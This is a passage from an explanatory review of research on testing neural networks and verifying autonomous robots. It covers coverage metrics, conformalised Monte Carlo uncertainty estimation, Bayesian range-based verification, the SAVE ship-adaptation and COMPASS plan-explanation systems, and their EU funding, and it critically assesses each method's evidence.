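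They also checked whether coverage rises when a test set produces a more even mix of answers. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relationship. For sets of 100 images, IDC's correlation averaged 0.298, which was better than the older measures but about half the score of Neuron Path Coverage. For sets of 500, it averaged only 0.227, while one older measure reached 0.534. Results varied widely between networks. With 100 images, IDC's correlation was 0.91 on one network and −0.36 on another. IDC's main advantage was speed. It took 1 to 13 seconds to score 1,000 images, compared with 9 to 203 seconds for Neuron Path Coverage.

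This is the most direct outside test of IDC, and its result is unfavourable. But producing an even mix of answers is different from finding faults. The testers were also promoting their own measure, and they acknowledge that their versions of competing tools may differ from the originals.

The dispute was still open in 2026. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, criticise Neural Coverage, a 2023 measure of how widely neurons' outputs vary. They set three conditions for any coverage measure, and Neural Coverage fails all of them: adding tests must not lower the score, the order of the tests must not matter, and the score must have a known maximum. For example, if a neuron outputs +10 and −10 on two tests, the variance is 100, but adding tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. The measure's designers had proposed counting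 only increases, but Kim and colleagues found that changing the order of the tests could then lower the score by up to 10.42%.

IDC meets all three conditions because it counts combinations from a fixed list. In this respect, the 2020 design is better than its more elaborate successor.

Kim and colleagues make another argument that does affect IDC. They say that coverage differs from the ability to reveal faults, and that a good measure need not give adversarial images a higher score. A test set of only rare cases might expose many faults and still leave most ordinary behaviour untested. Their argument undermines the adversarial experiments in DeepImportance and DeepKnowledge, where higher scores served as evidence of effectiveness. It also weakens the case against coverage, since a measure that fails to predict faults can still show engineers what they haven't tried. Kim and colleagues recommend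 test sets that mix ordinary, borderline, rare and adversarial cases. A coverage score is most useful for finding gaps in such a mix, and a high score doesn't justify assuming that the network is safe.

### From test results to safety cases

Both early papers propose future work on safety cases, which are assurance cases about safety. Eniser and colleagues hoped that repairing suspicious neurons would help engineers build safety cases. Gerasimou and colleagues planned to examine how DeepImportance results could become part of a safety case. Both papers cite the ENTRUST research and the doctoral thesis of Tim Kelly, who had worked on ENTRUST's assurance argument. Gerasimou evidently saw network testing as a possible source of evidence for the kind of argument he had already helped to design.

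Neither paper builds such an argument, and it would be difficult to build one. ENTRUST can use a verification result as evidence because the result shows whether a system meets a stated requirement, such as a success probability of at least 0.96. There is no comparable requirement for an IDC of 65.8%, because nobody has established which score corresponds to an acceptable failure rate. The score could support a narrow claim, such as that the tests triggered about two thirds of the activity patterns among six influential neurons. The claim that the network recognises pedestrians reliably would need other evidence. The future work planned in *DeepKnowledge* covers object detection, cheaper training data and smaller networks, but not safety cases.

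## Uncertainty and verification for autonomous robots, 2024 to 2026

A coverage score describes a set of tests, so it can't be used to predict whether a network will misread the next image. Gerasimou's later papers present ways to estimate uncertainty while a system runs, in the answers of neural networks and then in the models that robots use to check their plans.

### Conformalised Monte Carlo prediction

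*Robust Uncertainty Quantification Using Conformalised Monte Carlo Prediction* (Bethell, Gerasimou and Calinescu, 2023), which appeared at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in 2024, presents MC-CP, a method that combines two existing techniques.

Monte Carlo dropout is one way to estimate how uncertain a neural network's prediction is. Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons, and engineers normally use it only in training, to stop a network relying too heavily on a few connections. Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on after training. The network processes the same image many times with different neurons switched off, and the average of the results is the prediction. If the results vary widely, the prediction is uncertain.

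Engineers usually fix the number of passes in advance. MC-CP instead stops once the variance for every class has barely changed for several passes in a row. With a limit of 1,000 passes on CIFAR-10, it used 500 on average, which cut the time per image from 35.5 seconds to 18.0. That is still far too slow to avoid a collision. A looser stopping rule used 31 passes, which would take about a second at the same speed, but it produced more errors and longer lists of possible answers.

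These lists come from the other technique, conformal prediction, which returns a set of answers instead of one. It works with any trained model, as Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) explain in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. A simple version that aims to include the right answer 95% of the time works like this:

1. Engineers set aside some labelled images that the network has not trained on, say 99.
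2. They score the network's error on each one as 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct class.
3. They take the 95th smallest score. Suppose it is 0.92.
4. For a new image, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 1 − 0.92 = 0.08. If the network gives bird 60%, aeroplane 25%, ship 10% and frog 5%, the set is bird, aeroplane and ship.

MC-CP applies a more elaborate version, called RAPS, to the averaged probabilities from the dropout passes. RAPS adds up the class probabilities, starting with the most likely class, and penalises large sets.

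The 95% rate is guaranteed only if the data are exchangeable, an assumption that Jeary, Kuipers and colleagues state in *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction*. The held-out images and the new ones must be as alike as if someone had shuffled them together and split them at random. If engineers use daytime images for the held-out set and the robot works at night, the guarantee no longer applies. The rate is also an average, so a network could reach 95% overall and do much worse on cyclists.

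Another possible problem with MC-CP is that the published algorithm mentions dropout passes only for new images. If engineers score the held-out images with a single ordinary pass, the two sets of scores are not comparable, and the guarantee doesn't follow from the theory. The main evidence for the method would then be its measured error rates.

The table shows how often the set missed the right answer, followed by the average size of the set. The target was 5%.

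| Dataset | Simple conformal prediction | RAPS | MC-CP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 5.07%, 3.5 classes | 3.29%, 4.4 classes | 1.47%, 4.1 classes |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 4.92%, 39.3 classes | 4.83%, 41.7 classes | 3.54%, 39.3 classes |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 4.85%, 97.5 classes | 4.57%, 107.8 classes | 3.99%, 97.2 classes |

MC-CP made fewer errors and returned smaller sets than RAPS on all three datasets. The comparison with the simple method is less clear, because on CIFAR-10 the simple method came closest to the target and had the smallest sets, even though Bethell and colleagues criticise conformal methods for returning larger sets than necessary.

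A set of 97 possible answers is of little use to a robot. The set was that large mostly because the network was weak, misclassifying 81% of the Tiny ImageNet images by itself. With VGG19, a much larger network, MC-CP's average set fell to about 32 classes.

MC-CP can also predict numbers, for which it returns an interval. On a dataset of concrete strengths, the intervals from an ordinary network contained the true value only 20.6% of the time, against a target of 90%. An established conformal method reached 90.3% and MC-CP 93.4%, though MC-CP's average error was higher, at 0.44 compared with 0.37. Bethell and colleagues planned to extend the method to object detection, which a robot would need to locate objects around it.

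### Bayesian verification with ranges

*Bayesian learning for the robust verification of autonomous robots* (Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single estimates in the Markov model with ranges to reduce the effect of the estimation errors that limited the doctoral work. The models also describe how long each step takes, so they use rates, such as failures per hour.

Bayesian estimation starts with a prior belief and updates it as data arrive. For events that happen regularly, the updated rate is:

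λ = (t₀λ₀ + n) / (t₀ + t)

Here λ₀ is the rate that experts expect, t₀ is the number of hours of data they think their belief is worth, and n is the number of events in t hours of observation. Experts may disagree about λ₀ and t₀, so the method accepts a range for each and calculates the lowest and highest results. If they expect 0.1 to 0.2 failures an hour and treat this belief as worth 10 to 20 hours of data, the range narrows to 0.133 to 0.167 failures an hour after 6 failures in 40 hours.

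Catastrophic failures need a different approach, because there may be none to count. Engineers state only a partial belief, for example that they are 50% confident the failure rate is at most 1 in 5,000 hours. The method finds bounds that hold for every prior distribution consistent with this belief. The upper bound falls as the robot runs without an accident, but not below a limit, which is 1 in 2,500 hours in the paper's simplified formula for this case. The result therefore depends heavily on the engineers' initial belief, which is hardest to justify for rare disasters.

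The model checker takes these ranges and returns a range for each requirement. If the probability of mission failure must not exceed 5%, a plan with a range of 2% to 4% is acceptable, but one with a range of 3% to 7% may not be, even though a single estimate of 4.5% would have passed.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method in a simulation of an underwater robot that inspects six chains anchoring floating wind turbines. When marine growth hides a chain, the robot can clean it with a water jet, but each attempt uses energy and carries a small risk of serious damage. The controller rejects any plan that has more than a 5% probability of mission failure or is expected to use more energy than the robot has left. It then chooses the plan that cleans the most chains.

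At the third chain, all eight of the controller's possible plans were acceptable at first, and it chose the one that cleaned the most chains. The attempt failed, which used energy and lowered the estimated chance of success, leaving seven acceptable plans. Another failure left five. The robot tried once more and succeeded. By the time it reached the last chain, it had skipped one of the others.

This shows that the controller can revise its plans as evidence arrives. But the plans it rejected at the third chain broke the energy limit, so this example is weak evidence of how it handles the risk of damage. The case study also doesn't compare it with a controller that uses single estimates, so it can't show how many bad decisions the ranges prevent.

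The ranges can also be wrong. In separate experiments, when a heavily weighted prior missed the true rate, the estimates needed many more observations to approach it. Zhao and colleagues add that the method needs expert modellers and that it takes more computation as the number of unknown rates grows.

### SAVE: ships outside their design conditions

A robot may also meet conditions outside its operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions under which it is designed to work safely. SAVE, which Vázquez and colleagues presented in April 2026, adapts a ship's controller when conditions move outside the ODD.

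Engineers first divide the ODD into situations. In the paper's example, a situation combines the number of nearby vessels of type A (none, low or high), the number of type B, and the time to a possible collision (short or long), which gives 18 combinations. Simulations supply the probabilities of moving from one situation to another or to a failure. At sea, SAVE then repeats these steps:

1. It identifies the current situation and updates the probabilities from what the ship has observed.
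2. It calculates the probability of each failure and compares it with the limit. The amount by which a probability exceeds its limit is the criticality score.
3. If the current situation breaks a requirement, it scores all the others and blocks the worst one.
4. It recalculates the scores and continues blocking until the requirements hold or it reaches a maximum number of blocked situations, set at four in the experiments.

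Vázquez and colleagues tested SAVE on 20 variants of a simplified simulation. Without adaptation, the ship broke at least one requirement in every variant. SAVE avoided violations in 14. All six failures involved the near-collision requirement and had criticality scores above 0.04.

But the requirements were extremely weak. Over the next 50 situations, the probability of having too little time to react had to stay below 0.99, and the probability of a near-collision below 0.95. If the risk were the same in every situation, a ship could have a near-collision about once every 17 situations and still meet the second limit. The probabilities after adaptation may have been much lower, but the paper reports only whether they met the limits. The fourteen successes show that the method can bring a model back within set limits, but not that the ship is safe in the ordinary sense.

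Blocking also makes the ship look safer in the model than it may be in practice. In the model, a blocked situation has no way out, so the ship stays there and cannot fail later. But blocking represents an emergency stop, and another vessel can still hit a stopped ship.

The test of unexpected conditions was also limited, because Vázquez and colleagues represented them by randomly changing the probabilities of moving between known situations. The model cannot represent a hazard that fits none of its categories, such as a drifting container. The researchers describe their results as preliminary and plan to use a more complete simulation from an industrial partner.

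### COMPASS: explaining a robot's plan

COMPASS, which a second team led by Vázquez presented at the same conference, uses a large language model to explain plans to people who work with robots. They may need to understand a plan before they can question it. COMPASS adapts each explanation to the reader by choosing from two levels of detail, two tones and three formats.

The right choice depends partly on the reader's attention and comprehension, which the software cannot observe directly. Vázquez and colleagues therefore use a partially observable Markov decision process, a model in which some of the state is hidden. COMPASS keeps a probability for each level of attention or comprehension and chooses the options with the highest expected acceptance. It learns from whether earlier readers accepted or rejected explanations.

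In one scripted example, AI experts had accepted the paragraph format 29 times and rejected it 8 times. When these counts changed to 34 and 57, the estimated acceptance rate fell from 77% to 38%, and COMPASS switched to a step-by-step list. When the expert's predicted attention dropped at the end of a long day, it switched to a short set of bullet points. COMPASS assumes that a working attention predictor exists but does not include one, so the prediction was an input to the example.

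One case study was a construction site where three robots and a worker share tasks such as plumbing and painting, and the other was an agricultural mission. In each, 32 people rated the detail, tone and format of an explanation from 1 to 5. They then chose the options they preferred, read a new explanation and rated it. The table counts individual ratings that rose, stayed the same or fell.

| Participants | Construction: rose / same / fell | Agriculture: rose / same / fell |
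|---|---|---|
| 15 AI experts | 21 / 14 / 10 | 24 / 10 / 11 |
| 13 non-experts | 16 / 10 / 13 | 17 / 15 / 7 |
| 4 finance and management experts | 3 / 2 / 7 | 4 / 3 / 5 |

Ratings improved more often than they fell among AI experts and non-experts, but the opposite was true in the finance and management group. That group had only four people, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The study also did not test the main idea, that COMPASS can infer a reader's attention and adapt to it. Participants told the researchers which style they wanted, so the ratings show only whether people like explanations in the style they requested. An explanation that readers accept may also still be wrong. For a safety-critical system, a useful further test would be whether readers notice a bad plan more often after reading the explanation.

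COMPASS also uses language models to turn a written description of a mission into a file for the planning software. All three models tested produced readable files for 20 versions of each case study. But on the construction site, the planner found a workable plan for all 20 files from DeepSeek-V3.2 and for only 4 each from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Vázquez and colleagues attribute the failures to incomplete descriptions, such as one in which no robot or worker could do the finishing work. If DeepSeek received the same descriptions, it may have filled the gaps with abilities that nobody had specified. A plan based on those abilities would be worse than no plan, since the real robots could not carry it out. The researchers recommend that a person check the descriptions.

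### SOPRANO, AI4Work and other 2026 work

COMPASS received funding from SOPRANO and AI4Work, two European Union Horizon Europe projects. SOPRANO also helped to fund MC-CP. Gerasimou's University of York home page doesn't list his role in either project, so the papers are the clearest evidence of what he contributed.

SOPRANO develops teams of several people and several robots for manufacturing, construction and food production. CORDIS's *Human-robot collaboration for European industries* lists a coordinator in Bremen, 17 other participants and two partners that contribute without signing the grant agreement, one of which has a York address. The first reporting period began on 1 October 2023, and a page from the National Technical University of Athens, *Socially-Acceptable and Trustworthy Human-Robot Teaming for Agile Industries*, gives the duration as "40". If this means months, SOPRANO will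 end in January 2027. Its planned products include tools for testing machine-learning models and simulators for testing robot teams, according to CORDIS's periodic report, *Socially-Acceptable and Trustworthy Human-Robot Teaming for Agile Industries*. Both are close to Gerasimou's earlier research.

AI4Work studies how to divide work between people and machines when the best division keeps changing. For example, a robot might take over more of a task when a worker is tired and hand it back when its own confidence is low. CORDIS's *Human-centric Digital Twin Approaches to Trustworthy AI and Robotics* describes pilots in logistics, manufacturing, construction, healthcare, education and agriculture. It also covers planning methods that account for workers' mental and physical states, much as COMPASS is meant to do for readers.

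ATB, a research institute in Bremen, coordinates the project, which runs from 1 January 2024 to 31 December 2026, according to FBK's *AI4Work*. The EU granted the project about €6.8 million, and Research.fi's *Human-centric Digital Twin Approaches to Trustworthy AI and Robotics* lists the University of York as a participant.

The ULTIMATE project, backed by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, was COMPASS's third funder. Gerasimou also co-wrote *Verification of Multi-Model Stochastic Systems* with Calinescu, Vázquez and others for the 2026 International Conference on Software Engineering. The SAVE team names this work as a possible way to verify larger systems, a problem Gerasimou has faced since his doctorate.
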